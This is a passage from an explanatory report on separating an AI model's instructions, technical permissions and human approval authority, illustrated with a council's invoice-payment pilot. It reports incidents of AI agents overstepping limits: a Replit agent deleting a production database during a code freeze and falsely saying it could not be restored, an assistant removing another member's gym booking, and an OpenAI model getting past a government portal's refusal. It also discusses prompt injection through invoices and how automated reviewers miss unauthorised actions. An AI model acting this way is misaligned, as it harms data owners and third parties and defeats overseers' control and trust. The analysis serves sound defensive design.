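The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. This did not require the chatbot to have authority, so the tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot could change the airline's fare rules. Hedley (2024) cautioned in a message to a mailing list of lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*,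 that this was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The decision still illustrates that an organisation can owe money for what its software tells people, even if it never gave the software any power to make promises.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, a taxpayer asked the tax office to cancel the interest on his debt. He owed about $1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest. An officer typed details into a computer template, and the system produced and sent a letter the officer had not read. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Relying on the letter, the taxpayer borrowed money and paid on time. In 2016 the office decided to cancel only part of the interest, and the taxpayer argued that the letter had already settled the matter.

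All three judges read the letter as an agreement to accept that sum in full, but two held that the office had made no decision about the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that a more senior colleague had to approve anything over $75,000. He had the authority to cancel all the interest himself.

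Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. An authorised officer had deliberately caused the letter to go out, and Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if the office could disown the letter because of what the officer had privately intended. He observed that Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and that some statutes treat a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

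The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused permission for a further appeal, so the result stands. The majority described their test as general, said it may not suit every issue, and called the facts unusual. The court also refused to consider the taxpayer's arguments that the letter created a contract or that the office could not fairly go back on it, because he had not raised them at the trial. The case therefore does not establish that a public body can always disregard an automated letter it has sent.

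The two outcomes are compatible because the tribunal was compensating a customer for careless information, while the court was deciding whether an official had used a statutory power. Suppose the council's assistant emails the works officer that two budget officers have approved a £12,000 payment when neither has looked at it. On the Australian majority's reasoning there is no approval, because no budget officer reached a conclusion. Kerr's reasoning could lead to a different result if a budget officer had sent the message through the assistant without reading it, but he too started from a person with authority. Neither decision binds a British court or supports the idea that an assistant can approve a payment alone.

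A council can still decide some matters in advance. Its members could resolve that the finance system will pay any invoice under £500 that matches a purchase order and a delivery note. The members have then exercised their authority, and software applies their rule to each invoice. A resolution that let the assistant pay "any reasonable invoice" would leave the assistant to judge what is reasonable. Such a resolution would be open to legal challenge, because the English statute does not list software among the bodies and people to whom a council may delegate.

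### Authority to oversee a system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not define authority, but Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, including disregarding the system's output and stopping the system. An employee who monitors a system but needs a manager's consent to stop it would probably not qualify. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera, at least two people with that authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The council's line P3 is similar.

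The EU planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers. Invoice processing is not on the list, and the Act would not normally bind a British council. Even where the Act applies, authority to stop a system is different from authority to spend money. The council's IT manager may be able to switch the assistant off at any time and still have no power to approve a payment.

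### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or program may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. A second person may notice an honest mistake, and a dishonest officer needs an accomplice. If the council applies the rule fully, a £12,000 payment for salt has four steps:

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Works officer | Confirms that the salt arrived and asks for payment |
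| Draft | Assistant | Enters the payee, amount and reference |
| Approve | Two budget officers | Decide that the council should pay |
| Release | A third budget officer | Checks that both approvals match the draft and sends the money |

P3 requires only that two people who did not request the payment approve it. The council would have to add the rule about a third officer, and a small finance team may not have one to spare. If one approver also releases the money, she still needs the other's approval. Payments up to £10,000 are riskier because a single budget officer could both approve and release them, without anyone else in finance seeing them before they left.

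The assistant is less independent of the works officer than its separate row suggests. It drafts what she asks for, often from documents she supplies, so a mistake in her request carries through to the draft and the budget officers have to catch it.

Approving officers are less likely to notice an error if the assistant also writes the summary they rely on. If the assistant misreads a £1,200 invoice as £12,000, the draft payment and the summary will both show the wrong amount, and an officer who compares them will find nothing wrong. Hostile text in an invoice could also affect both documents.

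A second copy of the assistant would not restore the separation, because two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake when they read the same invoice. A different model would help somewhat, but the council would gain more by showing the approvers the invoice, the purchase order and the payment as the finance system recorded it.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that Anthropic built for its coding assistant, Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers withheld the assistant's own explanations from the reviewer so that the assistant could not talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer performed worse on unauthorised actions when they included those explanations and the results of tool calls. Human approvers may be open to the same persuasion, so the council could let them read the assistant's summary only after they have seen the documents.

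### What makes an approval valid

For the council's payments, an approval should meet six conditions:

1. The approver has authority over this payment, under the schedule, at the time of approving.
2. The approver did not request the payment and is not acting on the requester's orders.
3. The approver sees the payment that the finance system will actually make, including the payee, the bank account and the amount.
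4. The approval covers that payment and no other.
5. The approval has an expiry time, and the money leaves before then.
6. The approver gives it by a means that the assistant cannot use.

The Australian tax officer's mistake about his own limit is a good reason for software to check the first condition against the schedule instead of asking the approver. He thought he had less authority than he did, but a budget officer who overestimates her authority could cost the council money. The tax officer's letter also illustrates the third condition, because he had not read it and did not know what the template would add to what he had typed.

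The second condition requires more than having a different person approve the request. A junior budget officer may feel unable to refuse a payment her manager requested. P3 excludes only the person who made the request, so it would allow her to approve the payment.

The sixth condition rules out some convenient approval methods. If budget officers approve payments by replying to an email, an assistant working through an officer's borrowed account can write the reply itself. It can also approve a payment if it can click the "approve" button in an open browser session. Requiring a separate login with a physical security key would prevent both. A delegated access token is not a substitute for that login, because it identifies the officer the assistant is working for but does not show that she approved anything.

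### A £12,000 payment that changes

On Monday the works officer asks the assistant to prepare a payment for a £12,000 salt invoice, and it creates draft 2231. Two budget officers check the draft against the invoice and approve it that afternoon. Their approvals expire on Friday at 17:00. On Tuesday the supplier sends a corrected invoice that adds £600 for delivery. The assistant has the right to draft payments, so it changes the amount to £12,600.

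If the finance system links approvals only to the draft's number, it finds two approvals for draft 2231 and allows the release, even though nobody has approved £12,600. The extra charge may be proper, but the budget officers had no chance to ask whether the contract price already included delivery.

To prevent this, the approval record should store the payee, bank account, amount and invoice number. Software can turn these details into a hash, a short code that will almost certainly be different if any of them changes. Before release, it recalculates the code from the current draft and compares it with the one the officers approved. Here the codes differ, so the software refuses the release and sends the draft back to both officers. The same check handles other changes:

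| What happens after both approvals | What the council needs before release |
|---|---|
| The amount rises to £12,600 | New approvals from two budget officers |
| The amount falls to £9,800 | A new approval from one budget officer |
| The supplier's bank account changes but the amount does not | Confirmation from the supplier by a known phone number, then two new approvals |
| Nothing changes, but nobody releases the payment until the next Monday | Two new approvals |
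| The assistant corrects a spelling mistake in an internal note | Nothing more, if the note is not among the stored details |

A change to the draft between the two approvals is easier to miss. If one officer approves £12,000 in the morning and the other approves £12,600 in the afternoon, the draft has two approvals, but each amount has only one. Software that only counts approvals would release the payment.

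The officers could avoid some repeat work by approving any amount up to £12,600. That approval is valid if the officers, rather than the assistant, set the limit and have the authority to approve the full £12,600.

### Whether people review what they approve

An approval can meet all six conditions even if the officer clicked "approve" without thinking. In software development, users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, up from an earlier 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless.

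An experiment in the same post is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

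The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so a budget officer who answers for public money may take more care. Anthropic also published the results to support making its own reviewer the default. The decline during sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, the testers who saw the most requests may have been less careful from the start.

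People appear to examine larger proposals more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and many of the rejections may concern the method rather than any danger. Even so, the difference suggests that approvers do better with a few substantial questions than with a long series of small ones.

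Besides fatigue, approvers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments they could see. Budget officers approve relatively few payments over £10,000, so automation bias may matter more to them than fatigue. If the assistant writes "matches purchase order" beside a payment, an officer may not open the purchase order.

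### Fewer requests and risk tiers

One response is to ask for approval less often. Users who get too many requests find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If the council required approval each time the assistant opened an invoice, its officers would probably soon ask for a blanket exemption.

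Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the assistant more often, which suggests they were still supervising it. Supervising by interruption can work well for code, because a developer can watch the work and undo most changes. It is less suitable for payments, because an officer who interrupts after the money has gone may not get it back.

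Risk tiers limit the need for approval to actions that could do serious harm. As Anthropic describes it, auto mode lets Claude Code read files, search text and make edits inside the current project without review. It allows the edits because developers can inspect and reverse them. Other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go to an automated reviewer unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

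In the council's version, the assistant could read works invoices and draft payments without asking, and a budget officer would have to approve every release. P3 adds a higher tier based on amount, but amount is an incomplete measure of risk. A change to a supplier's bank details belongs in the highest tier because it can redirect every later payment, even though the change itself moves no money.

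### Automated reviewers

The third response is to have software review the actions. Anthropic's reviewer is an AI model that receives only the user's messages and the assistant's proposed actions. A quick first check gives a yes or no answer and tends towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning more carefully. Its instructions are to treat anything the assistant chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

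The second stage reduced unnecessary blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% across 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The full process missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" proposed code did not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

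Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, later supplied new attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. The share of synthetic attacks that the reviewer missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and the people who used each mode may have differed in other ways, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

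In the experiment with paid testers, adding human review to automated review would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Human approval adds more when the person has information that the software lacks, such as whether the salt was delivered or whether the supplier is in dispute with the council.

An ordinary program can do much of the council's checking without an AI model. It can confirm that two different budget officers approved the payment, that neither requested it, and that the amount and bank account have not changed. An AI reviewer is more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether "de-icing product, bulk" on an invoice is the road salt on the purchase order. Like the assistant, it can misread the documents, so an officer should be able to see why it passed or stopped a payment.

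Passing these checks is still not an approval. Anthropic's reviewer infers permission from the user's messages, which makes sense when a developer is working on her own project and can decide what happens to it. But a works officer can clearly write "yes, pay it" and still have no authority over the payment. A reviewer could look up her limit in the schedule, but it would then be applying the council's decision about who may approve. A successful check could be enough to release the money only if the council had approved that class of payments in advance, as with the matching invoices under £500.

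Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the £12,000 salt payment, the council could use an automated reviewer to hold back a draft that does not match the invoice. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the draft goes to the two budget officers, who should receive the invoice and purchase order with it.

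## When the three limits disagree

For any action the assistant might take, the council can ask whether the instructions allow it, whether the technical permissions allow it, and whether someone with the authority to approve it has done so. If each answer is yes or no, there are eight combinations. Some of the examples below use the borrowed finance account with all ten rights, and others assume that an administrator has since narrowed its rights.

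| Instructions | Permissions | Authority | Council example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The works officer asks for a draft of the £4,200 salt payment | The draft waits for a budget officer |
| Yes | Yes | No | A parks supervisor asks for a draft payment on a works invoice | The assistant drafts it, and the draft looks like any other |
| Yes | No | Yes | The depot manager agrees that the assistant may read a delivery note in the stock system, where it has no account | The work stops, and somebody asks for more access |
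| Yes | No | No | An outdated instruction says to help every department with invoices, although P1 covers works only | The narrowed account cannot open a parks invoice, so the mistake does no harm until somebody widens the account |
| No | Yes | Yes | The council amends P5 to allow emails to suppliers, but nobody updates the instructions | The model declines work that the council wants done |
| No | Yes | No | The assistant could release a payment that nobody has approved | Only the model's compliance keeps the money from leaving |
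| No | No | Yes | The council agrees that the assistant may read parks invoices for joint salt purchases, but nobody changes the text or the settings | The decision has no effect yet |
| No | No | No | A hostile invoice asks for salaries after an administrator has removed access to payroll | The finance system refuses, even if the model follows the invoice |

If the permissions are narrower than what the council has authorised, an officer finds out the first time she can't get something she needs, but no similar failure reveals permissions that are too wide.

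### Forbidden in the text but open in the system

The council's ban on releasing payments is one example, since the borrowed account can still release them.

The same combination arose in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. By his account, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent to ask before acting. The agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune.

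Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database while working in development. The evidence for the freeze and the instructions comes from Lemkin's posts, although Masad acknowledged users' complaints about code freezes. In messages that Lemkin published, the agent also wrote that it had panicked and ignored his orders, but this is poor evidence of why it acted, since a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the database, and that he then restored it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* mentions "significant data loss", but his recovery of the data suggests that much of the loss was temporary.

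Lemkin had authority over his own data, and he had refused the change in his instructions to the agent. The agent's technical permissions did not keep it out of the live database. A freeze that a user declares in a conversation is only another instruction, and Lemkin complained that users of such services had no way to enforce one.

Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically. This separation would have prevented the deletion if the agent's credential had worked only on the development database. He also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risk to their code. This mode enforces a freeze if the software withholds the tools that make changes, but not if it just tells the model to plan. Replit's improvements to its restore function would have shortened the recovery but not prevented the deletion.

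### Open to someone without authority

Suppose a parks supervisor asks the council's assistant to draft a £3,000 payment on a works invoice. The assistant's instructions are to draft payments for works invoices when an officer asks, and its service account has permission to draft them. The supervisor, however, has no authority to request payments for works. Nothing blocks the request, because the instructions do not define "officer" and the finance system checks only the service account.

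This combination is hard to spot because the council can review both the text and the settings and find nothing wrong with either. The problem is that the wrong person made the request. The council may owe the money, but under its separation of duties, the person who requests a payment also confirms that the goods arrived, and the parks supervisor was not at the works depot when the lorry came. The budget officers would approve the draft believing that someone had checked the delivery.

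With delegated access, the finance system could identify the parks supervisor as the source of the request and refuse it. Delegated access would not stop a works officer from requesting payment on a £12,000 order she had no authority to place, because requesting works payments is part of her job. To catch that, software or a budget officer has to compare the order with her £5,000 limit.

### Authorised but blocked

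On a Friday, the depot manager agrees that the assistant may read the delivery note for the salt. The stock system's administrator is away until Monday, and the supplier is pressing for payment. The officer could open the note herself, which is safe but slow. She could also lend the assistant her login. Or she could persuade another administrator to give it an existing role that can read and change everything in the stock system, because a narrower one would take an hour to set up.

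Refusals create pressure to widen access because the problems they cause are easy to see. The officer knows which payment is late and whom to complain to. Nobody complains about access that is too broad, and an administrator who grants it usually hears only thanks. The officer's authority to prepare the payment also makes the request for wider access sound more reasonable than it is. The depot manager's consent covers one delivery note, not the rest of the stock system.

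Some refusals are correct even though someone has authorised the work. For example, the finance system may require a second budget officer's approval. So before anyone expands the account's permissions, the council should establish whether the block is a mistake or intentional. If it is a mistake, the administrator can grant access to that note for a day.

The model may also react to the block, as many models did to failed tools in the ToolPrivBench tests. It may look for another way to get the delivery note's contents without telling the officer.

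### Not mentioned anywhere

A supplier's invoice gives a new bank account, and the works officer asks the assistant to get the invoice ready to pay. Neither the plan nor the instructions mention suppliers' bank details, so it is unclear whether the job includes updating the supplier's record, and the model may well decide that it does. The finance system would allow the change, because the assistant is using a borrowed user account that has permission to edit bank details. But if no rule lets the officer change a supplier's bank details, she cannot authorise the assistant to do it.

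A gap in the plan can leave an action technically possible even though nobody had authority to allow it. If the model wrongly treats that action as permitted and takes it, the result is the same as if the instructions had permitted it.

A gym-booking case from Australia has this structure. On 10 August 2026 ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an AI assistant running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book him a class. The assistant first found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The assistant removed the person in first place and told Andrew he was now third. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it could not undo the change when he asked.

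The evidence comes from Andrew's account and the messages he shared. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice the next day, but the notice relays the ABC report and does not describe a separate investigation. Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that the gym's software company would not discuss security matters.

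Andrew had asked a question, and no instruction covered other members' places. If the reports are right, the missing limit was a permission check on each booking that let members cancel only their own. That check would have prevented the harm whichever assistant the member used. The gym's website displayed booking limits, but the underlying system did not enforce them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*.

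The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person review and approve an assistant's actions, especially when they may affect other users. Andrew was alarmed by what the assistant did, so he would probably have refused if it had asked first. But his approval would not have made the removal legitimate, because he had no authority over another member's place. Likewise, a works officer cannot approve a payment by confirming it.

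### Whether a system permits what it fails to block

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that one research task concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures. On 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and opened non-public files.

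OpenAI and the Australian government agree that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", as OpenAI concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company says it found no evidence that the model opened patients' records, and officials say the portal holds only aggregate statistics.

The finer details depend heavily on OpenAI's own review, and the company has changed its account. In its first email to Services Australia, on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In a later statement, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia independently confirmed the weakness in the portal five days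 after the email.

Someone could defend the model's conduct on the grounds that the portal answered its requests. On the public web, owners rarely give each visitor explicit consent. Visitors may normally read any page that opens, and they cannot inspect the owner's internal policies. By this argument, if a system returns a file, its owner has in effect agreed to the access.

This account fits ordinary published pages, but not what happened at the Medicare portal. Australian officials said the portal had denied the agent access before the agent found a way round, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agent "scaled the fence", as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports. An earlier refusal is evidence of what the owner wants, even if the system later fails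 to block the same visitor.

OpenAI's models also used three other Australian government sites, and these are harder to judge. Officials at first described all three as authorised access to public information, according to BOL News. OpenAI's later statement, as IT-Online summarises it, is less simple:

| Organisation | What the models obtained | Whether they were entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics | The material appears to have been public, although separate attempts to get past access controls failed |
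| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Public crime statistics, along with configuration and operational logs | The statistics were public, but the bureau is unlikely to have meant to publish its logs |
| Victorian health department | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics | OpenAI calls this unclear and says it depends on the agency's access policies |

OpenAI's answer about Victoria applies generally. Whether the access was proper depends on what the agency had decided to allow, and the system's response is only evidence of that decision. The evidence is strong for a statistics page that the agency links from its website but weak for a file of internal settings. A failure to block access should not count as permission, because the institutions with the poorest security would then be treated as having consented to the most access.

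The case also shows that permission settings may not match what a system actually allows. No administrator had granted the model a right to open the non-public files, but a fault let it do so. An institution that wants to know what could go wrong has to check what the running system will carry out, because anyone who checked only the settings in this case would have wrongly concluded that the model could not open the files.

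Either Services Australia or OpenAI could have prevented the breach. Services Australia could have found and repaired the weakness, which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called "not super-sophisticated" at a parliamentary hearing in October. OpenAI could have set a technical limit restricting the training environment to approved sources, which would have kept the model off the portal whatever its instructions were. The company says its models were supposed to use published statistics, but it may never have instructed the model to stop when a site refused it access.

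OpenAI has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off if a model in training interacts with the internet in a way it is not meant to. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, whereas the Medicare email came almost 12 weeks after the breach. Faster notification matters because, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports, Kwon agreed that nobody might have discovered the Medicare breach without the email. But the alarm and the restrictions did not prevent the New South Wales intrusion.

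### Whether authority reduces to permission

A sceptic might accept all this and still argue that two limits are enough, because "authority" is only a name for approval rules that nobody has coded yet. Suppose the council enters its whole schedule of delegations into the finance system, including every post, its holder and its spending limit. The system enforces line P3 and accepts approvals only from a physical security key, so it permits a payment exactly when the schedule authorises it. Staff no longer look at the schedule, because the system gives the same answer faster.

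A council that keeps its system settings up to date can rely on them for routine payments, and the coded rule is usually clearer than the paper one. The members could go further and resolve that the settings are the schedule, so that no second document can contradict them.

Suppose an administrator means to set a budget officer's limit at £10,000 but types £100,000. If authority were the same as permission, the officer would now have authority to approve ten times as much, and the setting could not be wrong. But the council would call it an error and correct it, and to do that it needs something outside the setting to check it against. The system could also control who changes the limits, perhaps by requiring two administrators, but somebody would still have to decide who those administrators are and what limits they may enter. That power comes from the members' resolution and the statute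 behind it.

Timing causes a second difficulty. Suppose the council withdraws a budget officer's authority at noon. An administrator enters the change at 16:00, but the officer's program obtained an hour-long access token at 15:50, and the finance system relies on the token until it expires. She can release payments until 16:50, four hours and fifty minutes after she lost the authority to do so:

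gap = time until someone enters the change + time left on the token

Fresh checks on every request can remove the second part, and faster administration can shorten the first. But if the members decide in a meeting, the decision reaches the software only when someone or something records it. A payment at 12:30 would pass every check and still be unauthorised. The sceptic could avoid this by having the members vote inside the system, with the change taking effect at once. That would work for a planned change of post, but not when an officer's authority ends through an event outside the system, such as her contract expiring under terms that nobody entered.

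Decisions that need judgement show another problem with reducing authority to permission. If the salt arrives damp, a budget officer may have to decide whether it is good enough to pay for in full. The council gave her that power so that someone would consider the question, just as the majority in the Australian tax case required a decision-maker to reach a conclusion. The system can require her to tick "goods satisfactory" and prevent anyone else from ticking it, but the recorded tick is the same whether or not she made a judgement. If her authority were simply her permission to tick the box, as the sceptic would say, an officer who ticked it without reading anything would have done all that the council asked of her.

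The sceptic could answer that the council should replace judgement with a rule, such as paying in full if the moisture is below 4%. Sometimes it should, as with the matching invoices under £500, but the members would then be answerable for setting the threshold at 4%.

Responsibility after the event also depends on a standard that the settings do not supply. If £12,000 goes to the wrong company, an auditor can learn from the log which account released it and which rule allowed the release. The auditor will also want to know who decided to pay, whether that person was entitled to, and whether they took reasonable care. The system could record some of this too, by storing the approvers' names and the documents they opened, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the approvers had done enough.

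The criminal law draws the same distinction. IBTimes UK describes three Australian offences that cover unauthorised access to data or unauthorised changes to it, each of which requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. If everything a system carried out were authorised, nobody could commit these offences by exploiting a fault. The knowledge requirement is hard to apply when an assistant acts, since Andrew had only asked about a place in a gym class. No one has reported charges in his case. *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government was still considering in October whether the Medicare breach had broken the law, while some experts called for charges against OpenAI.

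## Turning a planning document into statements that can be checked

Line P4 of the council's plan says that the assistant has no access to payroll. Suppose an administrator removes permission to read payroll from the assistant's account, tries to open the payroll system with that account and is refused. A colleague then searches the shared finance folder with the same account and finds last month's salary export. The administrator could report that P4 holds and the colleague could report that it fails, because "access to payroll" can mean access to the payroll system or to payroll data stored anywhere.

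P4 doesn't specify which account, systems or routes it covers. The assistant might reach salaries through the service account, an officer's login or the separate credential that connects a tool server to the finance system. The payroll system holds salaries, but so may the ledger, a printed report, an export, a search index or an email attachment. "Access" could mean opening a record, changing it or learning its contents some other way. P4 also doesn't name anyone to enforce it, so the payroll manager and the finance system's administrator can each assume that the other is enforcing it.

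### From a sentence to a statement

The council can turn each line into something testable in five steps:

1. **Name the account, the action, the object and any condition.** These are the parts of a permission, so an administrator can compare the result with a setting. For P4, the assistant's service account (account) reads (action) any record of a named employee's pay (object), at any time (condition).
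2. **State the expected result.** The payroll system should refuse the request, while a search should simply leave the record out. Permitted work needs an expected result too, because an assistant whose credential has expired would satisfy every prohibition in the plan.
3. **Name the limit that is supposed to secure the result:** an instruction, a technical permission or an approval.
4. **Name the setting or rule, and its owner.** The owner should be a post whose holder can change the setting and answers for it. "IT" is too vague.
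5. **Name the evidence that would show the statement holds.** The council should decide this before anyone starts looking, or it may settle for whatever evidence is easiest to find.

Security assessors in the United States work in a similar way. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a guide from the standards institute NIST, breaks each requirement into statements that begin "Determine if". To check that an organisation restricts its most powerful accounts, an assessor first determines whether it has defined who may hold them, since without that definition there is nothing to compare the accounts with. The assessor then determines whether only those people hold them. NIST has also published assessment cases. By its description, these give at least one action for each statement, with the method to use, the objects to assess and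 the information to obtain.

P4 needs a definition of payroll information before anyone can test it. If the definition covers only the payroll system, the export in the shared folder is allowed. If it covers every figure that includes wages, the assistant may lose access to purchase orders that list a contractor's labour costs. "Any record of a named employee's pay" avoids both problems, but it covers records in several systems, so P4 needs a separate check for each route and probably more than one owner. No setting can stop an officer from pasting a salary report into the conversation, so that route needs a rule for officers.

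### The six lines as statements

The table applies the five steps to the whole plan, with the settings as they were when the pilot began on the borrowed account.

| Line | Statement and expected result | Limit meant to secure it | Setting or rule, and its owner | State when the pilot began | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The assistant's account requests an invoice or purchase order from outside works: refused | Permission | Department filter on the account; finance system administrator | No filter; rights 2 and 4 open | The filter setting, a refusal for a parks invoice and a success for a works invoice |
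| P2 | The account tries to release any payment: no money leaves | Instruction | A sentence in the standing instructions; pilot manager | Sentence in place; right 6 open | Past compliance only, since the finance system would accept the request |
| P3 | Any account tries to release over £10,000 without valid approvals from two budget officers who did not request the payment: refused | Approval | Approval rule; head of finance. Its setting; finance system administrator | Setting covers officers' logins but exempts service accounts | A refusal with only one approval, and approvers' names checked against the schedule of delegations |
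| P4 | The account requests a named employee's pay through payroll, the ledger, exports or search: nothing returned | Permission | Payroll right; payroll manager. Ledger, folder and search rights; finance system administrator | Right 8 open; exports unchecked | The settings and a failed attempt for each route |
| P5 | The account sends email to a non-council address: refused | Permission | Rule for outgoing mail; email administrator | Right 10 open | The rule and a refusal for an outside test address |
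| P6 | The account makes any request after the pilot's last day: refused | Permission | Expiry date on the credential; no owner | No date set | The expiry date and a failed login the next day |

P2 is the only line the council meant to secure with an instruction alone. The fifth column shows that P1, P4 and P5 were no safer, because the permissions meant to secure them were missing. The administrator can turn P2's limit into a permission by removing right 6, and the evidence can then include a refusal.

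P6 has no owner because the pilot manager knows when the pilot ends but can't edit the credential, and the administrator who can edit it doesn't know the date. The plan also leaves open what happens if the council extends the pilot. Ross and Pillitteri's procedure for managing accounts covers a similar gap. An assessor checks whether the organisation has defined how soon somebody must tell account managers that an account is no longer required. The finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the assessor can give the second for lack of information. P6 would therefore count as a problem until somebody sets a date.

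Because P3 covers "any account", checking it reveals a different fault. The council's rule is about payments, but whoever configured the finance system applied it only to people, perhaps so that an overnight batch could run. An officer who tested the rule with her own login would be correctly refused and would miss the exemption.

The table still omits right 7, editing suppliers' bank details, because no line mentions it. To catch such a right, the council also has to go through the account's ten rights and look for a line that covers each one.

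### Refusal by default

The council could add a line that forbids changes to bank details, but a default-deny line, which limits the assistant to what the plan lists, covers every such gap. The administrator then allows the four rights the job needs (1, 3, 5 and 9) and sets the system to refuse everything else. The account loses right 7 even if nobody foresaw the danger. NIST's definition of least privilege takes the same approach. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it means "allowing only authorized accesses" that assigned tasks require, for both users and processes acting on their behalf.

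Surapani and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The software blocks both the salary look-up and the email because the user's task covered only reading the calendar. This works even if the software doesn't detect that the text in the invitation is malicious, whereas a filter that looked for suspicious wording would have to recognise each new version of the request.

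The default also means that nobody has to guess whether a request authorises an action the plan doesn't list. For example, a works officer might ask the assistant to get an invoice ready, and the invoice might give a new bank account. The plan doesn't list updating the supplier's record, so the assistant waits until someone with the power to allow the update decides. The default will sometimes delay useful work too, such as reading a delivery note in the depot's stock system.

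The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that incomplete or outdated lists of permitted actions may give an assistant access beyond what the organisation intended. Suppose an update lets the tool for drafting payments overwrite the supplier's stored bank details. The request would arrive under right 5, which the list allows, so the default would never apply. The council should recheck the list whenever a tool changes. It should also keep the prohibitions in the table as statements to test, in case an administrator later adds a right that is too broad.

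A line's wording affects where the council can enforce it. P5 forbids all outside email, so the mail system can apply it from the recipient's address alone. If the council amended P5 to allow outside emails that an officer had requested, the address would no longer be enough. Surapani and colleagues point out that if a check at the email service has no information about who delegated the task, it must either block every outside message or let doubtful ones through. The amended line would need a second check at a point that has access to the officer's request.

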